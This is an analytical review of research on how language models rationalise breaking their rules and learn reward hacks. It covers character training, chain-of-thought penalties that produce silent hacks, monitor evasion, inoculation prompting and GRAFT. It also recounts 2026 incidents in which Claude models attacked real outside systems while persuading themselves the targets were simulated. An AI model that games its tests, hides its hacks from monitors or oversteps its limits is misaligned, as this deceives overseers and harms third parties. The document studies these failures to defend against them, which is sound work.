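In the first kind of opposing RL, Khursheed and colleagues trained the model on two versions of each harmful request. Complying with the plain version reduced the model's reward, but giving a helpful answer to a version rewritten as a mathematics problem earned reward. They then tested the models on rewritten requests that had not appeared in training, and used a language model to judge which answers were seriously harmful.

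The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of these requests at the start and 82% after 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and were about level with the original after 120 steps. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but they still reached 65%.

Character training somewhat delayed the model's shift towards the behaviour that the new reward favoured. A model given the same character training without the rule against harm was slowed about as much, so that rule apparently did not cause the delay. The extra training may have moved the model further from the rewarded behaviour, regardless of its rules.

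The models' reasoning differed far more than their conduct. By the end of training, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers came after an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original gpt-oss-20b after the same opposing RL. In many of its other harmful answers, the original model seemed to treat the request as a standard optimisation problem.

Both models gave about the same number of harmful answers, so these percentages, which are shares of those answers, can be compared directly. If each model had answered 80 of 100 harmful requests, the character-trained model would have argued for setting its rules aside in about 74 answers and the original in about 27, leaving 6 and 53 harmful answers without such an argument. Character training would then have left the number of harmful answers unchanged but increased the number containing such an argument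 by 47.

This looks like displacement, except that displacement predicts that rationalised misbehaviour replaces misbehaviour the model openly calls a violation. In this experiment it mostly replaced answers in which the model's reasoning gave no justification. That may be an improvement for a developer who can read the chain of thought, since Khursheed and colleagues suggest that such arguments could reveal a model learning to break its rules during training. The reasoning of a model that treats a request for a weapon as an optimisation exercise contains no comparable sign.

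Part of the gap also has a more mundane explanation, which is that character training gave the models a habit of mentioning their rules. To produce the second stage of that training, the researchers prompted gpt-oss-20b to consider the constitution as it reasoned, and they kept only reasoning that agreed with the constitution. The harm rule also required the model to ask, before answering anything, whether the answer could help someone hurt people. When the opposing reward taught the trained models to answer anyway, a chain of thought that still began with the rule had to get from the rule to the answer somehow. The 92% and 34% therefore reflect both how often each model discusses its rules and how readily it bends them. Comparing only the harmful answers whose reasoning mentions a rule could separate the two.

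The reward design may also have encouraged arguments for an exception. Training punished answering the plain request and rewarded answering the same request in mathematical form, so the reward did contain an exception. But the reward design cannot explain the difference between the models, because gpt-oss-20b went through the same training and argued for exceptions much less often.

Khursheed and colleagues tried putting the constitution in the model's instructions and starting its reasoning with a reminder of it. Neither brought harmful answers back near their earlier level, so the models had not forgotten their rules. A developer who finds a model rationalising therefore can't expect to stop it by restating the rule.

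To rule out this kind of exception, all versions of the constitution also stated that a harmful request stays harmful however someone phrases it. One added that "arguments for an exception, however compelling, are addressed to the wrong party". The models' justifications mostly relied instead on the word "serious" or on the distinction between violent and other crime. Like those of Kunda's reasoners, these justifications required some material to draw on, which a general rule against harm always contains.

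The researchers call this part of the experiment very contrived, because half of each training batch used the mathematical disguise and the training directly rewarded the behaviour they wanted to observe. It shows what can happen under strong and consistent pressure, but it provides little evidence about how often the same thing happens when a few faulty tasks are scattered through a large training run.

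### Hacking on coding tasks

The 92% figure comes from harmful requests, so it can't be used as a rate of rationalised reward hacks. A request for help with stolen card details raises an obvious moral question, while a contradictory software test raises a narrower one about what the developer wanted. Khursheed and colleagues studied coding separately and got a different kind of result.

One experiment trained the original gpt-oss-20b and two character-trained models in coding environments, all of them exploitable. It then measured hacking on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests have been altered to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by hacking. On Impossible-LiveCodeBench, the part built from short programming problems, the original model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to hack, with or without tools.

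In a further run, questions about the constitution made up about a quarter of each training step. Some were about not gaming a metric, and the usual judge rewarded good answers. This did not reduce hacking. The models were learning to give the right answer about cheating in conversation while learning to cheat in code. This resembles the agent that Bengio, Metger and Baum describe, which respects its rules only in the part of training that rewards respecting them. Khursheed and colleagues acknowledge that constitution training might work better if there were more of it or if it took place in multi-step coding tasks.

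Outside coding, some effects of the character training persisted. After learning to hack, the character-trained models still cheated on School of Reward Hacks about half as often as the original model after the same training. This is evidence of a real reduction in cheating on tasks unlike those that rewarded hacking. The results on honesty were more mixed. After the training on harmful requests, the original model lied more on factual questions from the MASK benchmark, while the character-trained models barely changed. After the training on hacking, one character-trained model lied more, but so did models trained on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that nobody had deliberately made exploitable.

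The researchers also tested whether three Claude models of different strength, acting as monitors, could spot the hacks in transcripts with and without the tested model's reasoning. They set each monitor so that it wrongly flagged 2% of honest attempts. On the short programming problems, the monitors caught most hacks by every model, except that the weakest monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed more of the character-trained models' hacks when it could not see the reasoning. On Impossible-SWEbench, all three monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's.

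The results suggest that the character-trained models got past the monitors without persuading them, so the link to the arguments about harmful requests appears weak. Haiku's lapse on the short problems occurred when it could not read the reasoning, so the reasoning could not have persuaded it. Khursheed and colleagues attribute the difference on the longer tasks to which tasks the models hacked, since the character-trained models appeared to hack where hacks are harder to spot.

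A change of that kind can lower detection even if each hack is as visible as before. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks on simple tasks and 50% on difficult ones. It will catch 82% of the hacks from a model that makes four-fifths of them on simple tasks, but 66% from a model that makes two-fifths of them there, although neither model hides its hacks better. The character-trained models may have stopped making the most blatant hacks and kept the ambiguous ones, which would partly be a success for the training. Or they may have learned to hack on tasks that the original model left alone. Comparing the models on tasks that both hacked, and counting each model's hacks on every task, would show which happened.

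*Character Training Can Mitigate Reward Hacking, but Can Also Make It Harder to Detect* (Colognese and Ward, 2026) comes closest to testing whether training against reward hacking shifts misbehaviour into other forms. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Colognese and Ward gave models characters that favoured cheating, were neutral about it or opposed it, then used reinforcement learning to reward hacking. The anti-cheating models that learned to hack showed more motivated reasoning and committed more hacks that their reasoning never mentioned.

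Here the misbehaviour is reward hacking itself, and both of the less visible forms increased. The neutral models also provide a useful comparison, since they met the same reward without having learned to disapprove of cheating. But as the title indicates, character training can also reduce hacking, and the two findings pull in opposite directions when one counts rationalised hacks:

rationalised hacks per 100 attempts = hacks per 100 attempts × share of hacks that the model rationalises

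Suppose, with invented figures, that a neutral model hacks in 60 of 100 attempts and rationalises 20% of those hacks, or 12. An anti-cheating model that rationalises 50% of its hacks will produce more rationalised hacks than the neutral model if it hacks in 30 of 100 attempts (15 rationalised), but fewer if it hacks in 20 (10 rationalised). In general, if character training cuts the number of hacks to a third, users will see more rationalised hacks only if the rationalised share more than triples. The same arithmetic applies to hacks that the model doesn't mention.

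The result also covers only the anti-cheating models that learned to hack. If character training prevents some models from ever learning to hack, they should be counted too, with few hacks or none. In the example with 15 rationalised hacks, if only half of the anti-cheating models learned to hack and the rest had no hacks, the average over all of them would be 7.5, below the neutral model's 12. A developer deciding whether to use character training needs that average. For someone who already has a model that hacks, how such models reason matters more, because it determines whether a monitor will notice the hacking.

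The two experiments taught the rule differently. Colognese and Ward fine-tuned on examples to teach a single trait, an attitude to cheating. Khursheed and colleagues taught five rules with documents, examples and reinforcement learning, and then trained hacking in multi-step tasks. Training focused entirely on attitudes to cheating may influence behaviour on a coding task more directly than one rule among five. This would help to explain why Colognese and Ward reported that character training mitigates hacking, while Khursheed and colleagues found that it did not prevent hacking in code.

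### Whether reasons make a rule harder to argue away

If models argue that a rule does not cover the case at hand, an obvious remedy is to explain the rule's purpose. A model told why it should not help with violence ought not to treat a small blade as an exception. Some evidence supports this remedy. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a document of bare rules with one that also explained the values behind them. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the explanations made models less likely to reinterpret their rules to justify breaking them. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that explaining reasons can help good conduct carry over to new situations.

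Khursheed and colleagues tested whether that advantage survives opposing RL. They wrote three versions of their constitution, which differed mainly in the reason given for the rules. After the training on harmful requests, they asked each model about the same request, which concerned using stolen card details.

| Constitution | Reason for the rules | How the model argued its harm rule away |
|---|---|---|
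| Bare rules | None | The request is about crime but not violence |
| Assigned rules | The constitution assigns them | The crime is not lethal and causes no physical harm |
| Value-grounded rules | They serve America's interests | The user wants only an analysis |

Any of the three models could have produced any of these arguments. The models also had similar rates of harmful answers and of rationalisation. In the coding experiment, which left out the bare rules, the other two versions differed in hacking by no more than repeated runs of the same version did. The assigned rules did somewhat better in one variant of the training on harmful requests, but not in the other settings.

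The studies are compatible because they test the effect of reasons under different conditions. Li and colleagues tested models on fixed evaluations, with no later reward for breaking the rules. A reason can help a model interpret a rule when nothing rewards breaking it. Once something does, the model's interpretation may no longer decide the outcome. Misunderstanding the rule isn't why the model answers the request, so understanding it better doesn't stop the model from answering.

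This may also explain why the effects of character training have lasted in other work. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of training on documents about a constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning. Khursheed and colleagues observe that this reinforcement learning did not reward the opposite behaviour.

Several features of the experiment could, however, help explain the null result. The third constitution was based on loyalty to America, and its reason for avoiding harm was that other countries would otherwise distrust American AI. A model might hold more firmly to a rule based on concern for the people it could hurt. It is also easier to argue that a single answer about card fraud will not affect America's standing than that it will not affect the card's owner. Even the bare version of the harm rule was detailed and ruled out appeals to wording, so the reasons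 had less left to clarify than they would in a document of one-line rules. Each constitution went through character training only once, so variation between runs could have hidden a modest benefit.

A developer can fairly conclude that giving a model reasons for a rule does not remove the need to correct a reward for breaking it. The experiment leaves open the possibility that reasons might still help, even against rationalisation, when that reward is weak or absent.

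### After the reward has gone

In these experiments, the models that rationalised had been rewarded in training for the conduct they were defending. A developer who repairs the exploitable tasks wants to know what happens once that conduct is no longer rewarded. Khursheed and colleagues did not follow their opposing RL with a phase that rewarded refusing or leaving the contradictory test failing, and Howe and Carroll did not reverse their rewards. Their results support the claim that a model will rationalise when a learned rule conflicts with a reward, but they do not show that the rationalisation persists after that reward is removed.

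Such a follow-up would have to count the rationalised answers as well as measure their share of the harmful ones. Displacement would require the rationalisations to remain more common, or to appear more often in other conduct, than in a model that never received the contrary reward. A second useful comparison would be a model that received the contrary reward without character training, because it would show whether teaching the rule makes the rationalisations last longer.

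Nobody can predict the outcome from how well other trained habits last, because some last better than others. Khursheed and colleagues used the same character training to give models a preference for certain cheeses and a preference for America. Later reinforcement learning mostly left the cheese preference intact but often eroded the preference for America, even when it rewarded nothing that opposed either. They also cite research in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under further reinforcement learning, and other research in which some effects of alignment training disappeared.

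Distillation, the common practice of training new models on text written by older ones, could let rationalisation outlast the reward that produced it. The experiment by koghuashvili shows that the habit can spread this way, since its students became motivated reasoners by imitating a teacher that favoured gambles. A developer could therefore fix every exploitable task and still pass the habit to the next model by training it on the last one's transcripts.

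The main comparison used six copies of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba. Three learned from the motivated teacher and three from the original Qwen3.5-9B. The second group shows whether fine-tuning on similar examples from an ordinary teacher has the same effect. Each teacher supplied three sets of examples. The first set contained dilemmas that allowed either a gamble or a guaranteed payoff. The second contained dilemmas with a rule requiring the guaranteed payoff. The third was 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule, which is closer to the mixture a developer would use.

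The first set is the most revealing, because students could learn to rationalise from it even though a developer who searched it for violations would find none. koghuashvili finds this worrying, but the students may have picked up the teacher's preference for gambling rather than a general technique for getting round rules. When a student with that preference later meets a rule against gambling, it is in the same position as the models of Howe and Carroll, whose existing habit conflicted with a new rule. Training another student on the teacher's answers alone, with the reasoning removed, would help to distinguish the two explanations. If that student rationalised just as much, the preference would be enough to explain the result.

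Filtering the transcripts may not solve the problem. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined how unwanted traits pass from a teacher model to the student trained on its responses. They studied a version of Gemini that had been fine-tuned on examples but not trained with reinforcement learning, and compared its training with that of the open model Olmo. Two traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test, came largely from the teacher. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the trait, but deleting those prompts from the training data did not.

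Engels and Nanda consider subliminal learning as one possible explanation. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's traits even from text unrelated to those traits. As they describe it, this happens when teacher and student start from the same initial network. It might therefore have contributed to what the Qwen students learned from a Qwen teacher, but it would not explain why students built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama also became motivated reasoners. Those students must have learned from something in the text itself, such as the recommended choices or the way they are justified.

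That leaves some hope for a filter that looks for one-sided arguments instead of broken rules. Mild cases may be hard to detect, though, and Engels and Nanda suspect that they are one reason filters fail. Their results suggest that a developer would do better to rewrite the affected examples with a model that lacks the habit than to filter them out. They did not test this on motivated reasoning, and a third trait they studied, the expression of negative emotion, depended less on which model wrote the examples.

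## What happens when cheating is penalised, permitted or made unprofitable

Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating to see how it would change a model's reasoning. Developers usually want to eliminate cheating. They can penalise the shortcut itself or what the model writes about it. They can also stop the shortcut from earning reward, tell the model during training that it is allowed, or confine what the model learns from cheating to a part of the network that they later delete. Each measure blocks a different step in the argument for displacement, and each can reduce visible cheating without reducing the total.

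### Penalising what the model writes

Google accidentally penalised a model's reasoning when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the chain of thought. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this case as an example of why Google avoids penalising reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

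Over the course of training, hacking-related wording became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The figures below treat the solution features as a rough count of hacks and set the starting total at 100.

| Hacks | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
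| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Silent | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Mentioned hacks fell by about 9 and silent ones rose by about 35, a displacement ratio of about 4. But hacking often increases during training on exploitable tasks even without a penalty, so the ratio should be measured against an unpenalised copy of the model. If that copy had also reached 126 hacks, with its silent share still at 11.2%, the penalty would have turned about 32 mentioned hacks into silent ones and prevented none, a ratio of 1. If the copy had reached 150 hacks with the same silent share, the penalty would have prevented 24 and the ratio would be about 0.55.

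In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer exposed to this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning its hacks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had already found at OpenAI that adding a chain-of-thought monitor to the reward helps under light optimisation but teaches a model to hide its intent under heavy optimisation.

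Penalising a model's words leaves the reward for cheating in place. It also guarantees one of the conditions for displacement, because training now penalises the model more for recognising a cheat than for committing it. In Google's run, however, the model shifted into silence rather than sincere rationalisation, where a model writes out an argument for the shortcut and believes it. Silence and rationalisation need different remedies. The comparable run suggests that keeping the reasoning out of the reward should remove the pressure towards silence. This may not be enough to prevent rationalisation, because according to Bengio, Metger and Baum, reward can favour it even when nobody scores the reasoning.

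Silent hacks may still be detectable from a model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. This doesn't establish that models know they are hacking, as the title claims, because the signal might reflect the kind of code the model is writing rather than a judgement that the act is a cheat. To distinguish silence from sincere rationalisation, it would help to know whether the signal is just as strong after the model has argued that the rules permit the shortcut.

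### Penalising the act

If a monitor judges what a model does, the model has less to gain from describing it differently. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, tested such monitors on the small open model Qwen3-4B, in a coding task where the model could overwrite the tests that evaluated its solution. With no countermeasure, the model learned to do this in every run within about 100 training steps. The trained models passed by overwriting the tests about 79% of the time, and another 14% of the time they overwrote the tests even though their solution was correct. Before this training, the model hacked or tried to in 0.09% of cases.

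The researchers compared two uses of a monitor. A penalty subtracts reward from each flagged attempt, while screening drops the attempt so that the model learns nothing from it. With a monitor that was always right, hacking stayed at about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Models trained either way also solved more problems than one trained with the loophole closed. The remaining hacks under screening probably came from correct solutions that overwrote the tests. The monitor counted those as legitimate, so overwriting became increasingly common.

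Less accurate monitors sometimes failed, and one failed run shows the incentive at work. An attempt earned 0.5 points for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests, and the penalty took 3 points away. The monitor caught 90% of hacks, so once hacking had become common its average reward was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt that failed earned 0.5. Hacking therefore still earned more than honesty on problems the model couldn't solve. A penalty slightly above 3.3 would have reversed this. If the monitor also penalised one honest failure in ten, the penalty would have needed to exceed 3.75.

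The arithmetic doesn't fully explain the results. It favours hacking even more under a monitor with 70% accuracy, yet the run just described was the only penalised one in which hacking rose above 20%. Hacks were so rare at the start that early penalties may have discouraged them before enough had escaped detection. A monitor's overall accuracy was also a poor guide to how well it suppressed hacking, which depends mostly on the share of hacks it catches. A language-model judge that was right only about half the time caught roughly 85–95% of hacks, and using it as a penalty still gave protection. However, it also raised false alarms, and the models trained with it learned much less about coding.

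In most runs, the model either did not hack at all or ended up hacking 40–60% of the time. A developer who trains a model once and sees no hacking could therefore have been lucky.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* continues this work with two more tasks, a medical chat where the model can score by flattering the user and a biography task where it can score by inventing facts. With better-designed monitors, hacking on these tasks fell from 70–100% to 0%. In the coding experiments, however, models could learn to evade even highly accurate monitors if those monitors had systematic flaws. Monitors that gave the model more to learn from suppressed hacking better but were also evaded more. Adding easier problems could also reduce hacking, as one would expect if hacking helps mainly where honest work fails.

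Differences in what the monitors could detect probably explain why these studies appear to contradict Ward and colleagues, whose penalised model moved from one hack to another. Qwen3-4B had one main loophole in the coding task, and the best monitor detected every use of it, so the model had no other major loophole to switch to. Ward and colleagues gave their model three ways to cheat and a monitor that could not detect two of them. Displacement therefore depends less on penalties than on whether a profitable hack remains that the monitor misses.

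Neither result provides much evidence about motivated reasoning. Wong, Engels and Nanda switched off the model's reasoning mode in the coding runs to save money, so the model had no chain of thought in which to argue for a shortcut. Their results do show that an accurate penalty can reduce the total amount of cheating, which we would not expect if penalties only shifted cheating from one form to another.

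A developer also has to check whether a monitor is accurate, which can't be done from the training run alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers training in which an automatic verifier, such as a set of tests, decides which answers earn reward. Suppose the verifier accepts 1,000 answers. In one case all of them are correct, and in another 300 are hacks. The verifier labels the answers the same way in both cases, so the rewards, the updates to the model and the training logs are also the same. A monitor that relies only on those logs, however detailed, must therefore give the same result in both cases. For the same reason, the share of hacks can grow unnoticed while reward rises.

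Telling the two cases apart requires information from elsewhere, such as hidden tests or a person who checks the work. The researchers had hidden tests. Without them, a developer would have seen that the monitor no longer flagged anything in Ward and colleagues' penalised model, and might have wrongly concluded that the model had stopped hacking. Hu and colleagues also point out that a monitor that works early in training may stop detecting hacking later, so testing it once isn't enough.

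### Rewarding only honest answers

The displacement argument assumes that the task rewards cheating, so it doesn't apply when cheating earns nothing. The Qwen3-4B runs support this. Models trained on the coding problems with the loophole closed hacked about 0% of the time, even when the researchers opened it for evaluation, because they had never learned that overwriting the tests earned reward.

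Yet ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found a way to produce a hacking model from honest answers alone. They worked in four steps:

1. They gave a model coding problems with a wrong test among the examples, along with a prompt that encouraged hacking.
2. They discarded every response that hacked and kept only those with an honest solution.
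3. They removed the encouragement from the prompt and trained the model on the remaining responses, reasoning included.
4. They tested the model without any encouragement, and it hacked more than before.

The effect could appear even when the training and test problems came from the same distribution. Every final answer in the training data was honest, so the model must have learned to hack from the rest of each response.

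The most obvious explanation for the effect is that the model was trained on reasoning that dwelt on the tests. A model that learns to think about passing tests may then do whatever passes them. According to an appendix to *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% pointed out that one test was wrong. But the other half never mentioned a test, and most of those that one researcher sampled looked innocent. Some of the effect may therefore come from subtler features of the text, as in subliminal learning.

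This weakens the premise that a model can learn to cheat only from tasks that reward cheating. A developer could fix every exploitable task and still strengthen a model's tendency to hack, if the model thinks a lot about the grader before solving tasks honestly. Group relative policy optimisation would reinforce that thinking along with the solution. The risk seems greatest for a model that already reasons this way, such as the one that produced "The tests won't check this", the most common of Anthropic's eight forms of biased reasoning.

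Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, however, the experiment used one prompt when the model wrote its training examples and another when it learned from them, so the model learned to produce, without encouragement, the sort of reasoning that encouragement had brought out. The experiment also measured hacking, and the traces that mentioned tests were mostly frank about them. It is therefore evidence that hacking can persist without reward, but not that hacking turns into rationalisation.

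Reversing the prompts has the opposite effect. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, the model writes its responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and is then trained on them as if they had been written under a prompt that permits it. The model learns to behave well even when it has permission not to. This prevented models from learning to special-case code to pass wrong tests, overwrite evaluation functions, flatter users, or write to score well on a known grading scheme at the expense of quality.

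For impossible tasks, a developer can go further than removing the payoff and reward the model for stopping, as Anthropic's alignment environments do.

### Permitting the cheating

In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The method is meant for tasks whose flaws the developer can't find or fix. If training then strengthens the model's obedience to that instruction rather than a general readiness to cheat, the hacking should stop once the developer removes the instruction.

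Permitting cheating during training is meant to remove the resistance a model would otherwise have to overcome before it cheats. A model with permission can hack openly and doesn't need to argue that the hack isn't really a hack. The method is also meant to keep the cheating from carrying over to deployment.

In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, learning to hack coding tasks led to wider misbehaviour. An accurate penalty reduced the wider misbehaviour by keeping the model from hacking. Inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to hack, reduced it even though the model still learned to hack. The first result fits the common-cause hypothesis, since hacking and other misbehaviour fell together. The second complicates that hypothesis, because it shows that the same hacking can lead to much less misbehaviour when the model has permission. The wider misbehaviour therefore probably comes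 from the model's idea of what it is doing rather than from the hacking itself.

Permitting cheating during training has been less effective at reducing it afterwards. In the Qwen3-4B coding runs, some inoculated models rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, while others hacked almost all the time. The combination of prompts that reduced hacking most also did the most damage to the model's coding. In Ward and colleagues' arithmetic task, the best of several inoculation prompts similarly reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

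Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* describes further problems with inoculation prompting. The inoculated models in Anthropic's experiments still hacked when deployed and remained somewhat misaligned. Claude Opus 4.6, which Redwood thinks Anthropic probably trained with such prompts, still hacks on impossible tasks and sometimes on possible ones.

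The post's suggested explanation is that inoculation works only if the model hacks because of the instruction. When every training prompt recommends hacking, a model earns the same reward whether or not it takes the recommendation into account. Training may then favour a model that ignores the instruction and hacks regardless, and that model would keep hacking once the instruction is removed. If so, inoculation should weaken as training continues, and it should work better if some prompts permit hacking and others forbid it, with hacks rewarded or penalised accordingly. Mixing prompts in this way would require the developer to detect hacks on at least some tasks.

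Redwood proposes a different safeguard, called a spillway motivation after the channel that carries excess water safely round a dam. Before reinforcement learning, the developer teaches the model to want a high score on the current task and to regard this as acceptable in training. When the model hacks, training should then strengthen this harmless wish rather than more dangerous motives. In deployment, the developer tells the model that it will receive the maximum score whatever it does, so the wish gives it no reason to cheat.

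The proposal is relevant to motivated reasoning because, as Redwood observes, current models sometimes present their hacks as what the user wanted, for instance in some transcripts of OpenAI's o3 model. A model with a spillway motivation would have a true and permitted explanation for its hacks, and so would be less likely to give a false one. It might also disclose more readily that it was pursuing a high score, which would help developers find the flawed tasks.

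Redwood had no experimental results when it published the idea, and it lists several ways the idea could fail. Making score-seeking acceptable may lead to earlier and more frequent hacking. The desire for a high score could displace better motives, because it is enough on its own to earn full reward. Some hacks may also be reflexes, such as ending a program early so that the tests never run. Promising full reward would not stop a model that hacks by reflex, because it isn't hacking to get the reward. The same objection applies to a careless model that skips checks out of habit, whether or not anyone is scoring it.

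### Confining the cheating

Ward and colleagues offer an alternative to penalties called GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning. It lets the model learn to cheat, but tries to control where in the network the learning takes place:

1. The developer adds two sets of new neurons to the model, one to keep and one to discard.
2. The model attempts the training tasks with both sets switched on, and a monitor flags the hacks it recognises. The flags don't change the reward.
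3. Flagged attempts update only the neurons to be discarded. All other attempts update both sets.
4. In between, the model practises on separate tasks that offer no hacks, using only the neurons to be kept, so that it still works without the others.
5. After training, the developer deletes the neurons to be discarded.

The monitor does not affect the reward, so a hack earns the same whether or not the monitor detects it. Training therefore does not punish recognised cheating more than unrecognised cheating, and there is no reason to expect it to favour disguised hacks.

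On the arithmetic task, the full model replaced the tests in up to 38% of its attempts during training. After the researchers deleted the extra neurons, hacking of every kind dropped to nearly zero, compared with about 26% under the penalty. On a version of the task where hacking was impossible, the model also solved roughly 16 percentage points more of the problems than before training. When the researchers instead trained both sets of neurons on everything and then deleted one set, the model still hacked in about 22% of attempts, so the drop to nearly zero depended on separating the training of the two sets as well as on the deletion.

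The important test is how the model treats hacks that the monitor can't recognise, but it never used any on this task. It already had a hack that worked and wasn't penalised, so it had little to gain from finding another. In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, unrecognised hacks did occur throughout training. One task gave extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor missed only "indeed". A penalised model learned to say "indeed" all the time, while the model trained with GRAFT used both words and dropped both after the deletion. What the GRAFT model learned from the flagged hacks seems to have extended to the unflagged ones, although Ward and colleagues have only limited evidence about how this happens.

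Ward and colleagues also tested a version of GRAFT without reinforcement learning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks, and the monitor had labelled only a fifth of those hacks. When a prompt told the trained model to subvert the tasks, it never did. Under the same prompt, a model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked about 30% of the time, no less than before training. Ward and colleagues note that refusing such an instruction may not be desirable. Without the prompt, most methods produced few hacks and GRAFT had no clear advantage.

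GRAFT may remove useful skills along with the neurons it discards, and in several tasks the model ended up less capable than a penalised one. If the full model comes to hack on every attempt, it produces no honest work to learn from. Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which they knew penalties would fail, and did not measure how often penalties fail in real training. Their monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules, and a language-model monitor may behave differently.

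Whether the method would work against rationalised shortcuts depends on how a model represents them. An unflagged hack still earns full reward and updates the neurons that the developer keeps. If arguing for a special case uses the same internal features as admitting to cheating, the neurons that learn from admitted hacks should also capture most of the rationalised ones, and deleting those neurons would remove both. But if the argument leads the model to represent the shortcut as honest work, the habit would settle in the neurons that are kept. Ward and colleagues' models hacked by changing code or choosing words, and none of the experiments included a model that had to persuade itself that a hack was acceptable.

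## The Claude cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In Anthropic's security incidents, at least two models appear to have persuaded themselves that an attack was acceptable. The transcripts record hundreds or thousands of actions along with the model's reasoning, and the company could rerun its models from points within them. The incidents therefore provide unusually detailed evidence of how a capable model reasons when finishing a task risks causing harm. They don't show what effect training against cheating had, because nobody ran the same exercise on a copy of the model without that training.

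### What happened

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. Its instructions did not specify which systems it could attack. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

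| Model | What it did | How it described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its own target shut down | Part of a replica of the internet, meant for other contestants |
| Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data from a real company and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
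| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside machine after trying to abandon the task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as severe, so such conduct seems rare. But the search looked for signs of internet access, so it could not count cases where a model would have attacked a real system if it had been able to reach one.

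### How Mythos 5 treated the evidence

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the run, one at a time, and asked whether each was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real one. During the run itself, the model clearly interpreted the output that way in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. For 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and for 27% it didn't address the question. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the copies had to give an answer and the original did not, but even when the original took a view, it treated the output as evidence of a real system only about once in 73 times. Its instructions gave it a reason to expect a simulation, but that reason should have counted for less as evidence of a real system accumulated.

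Early in the run, the model came close to recognising that it was on the real internet. It took a barrier against automated sign-ups as evidence of this, and in its next step it wrote that uploading its package to the real repository would be a real attack and therefore unacceptable. It then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. It had kept its rule against real attacks but changed its view of the facts, as people do in Kunda's account of motivated reasoning.

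Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. An unbiased reasoner would have grown more worried over the run, because the model kept seeing signs that it was on the real internet.

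When a transcript becomes too long for the model to read at once, software replaces the older part with a summary. The share of answers acknowledging possible harm fell after the first summary, then jumped to about 40% after the second. The jump could mean that the accumulated text had been lowering the share, but the earlier fall counts against that explanation.

The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question described its reply as a private note that operators would not see. It did so in 27% of those answers, compared with 13% of ordinary ones, a difference Anthropic does not consider large. The replies to a second question are more damaging. When the model had admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or narrowed its plan only 7% of the time. The case described earlier, in which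 it lowered its risk estimate from 5% to 1 or 2%, was one of these exchanges. If the model had been reconsidering honestly, one would expect it to stop more often, although any single withdrawal could be an honest correction of a careless guess.

All of this fits motivated reasoning, but reruns from edited transcripts suggest imprudence as well. Anthropic went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and added details, such as certificate information, that made the environment look more real. The model then said that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%. In one rerun it wrote that it was looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". By the tests set out earlier, the model probably didn't need to believe that its target was simulated in order to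 go ahead, since it went ahead about as often when that belief was much less common.

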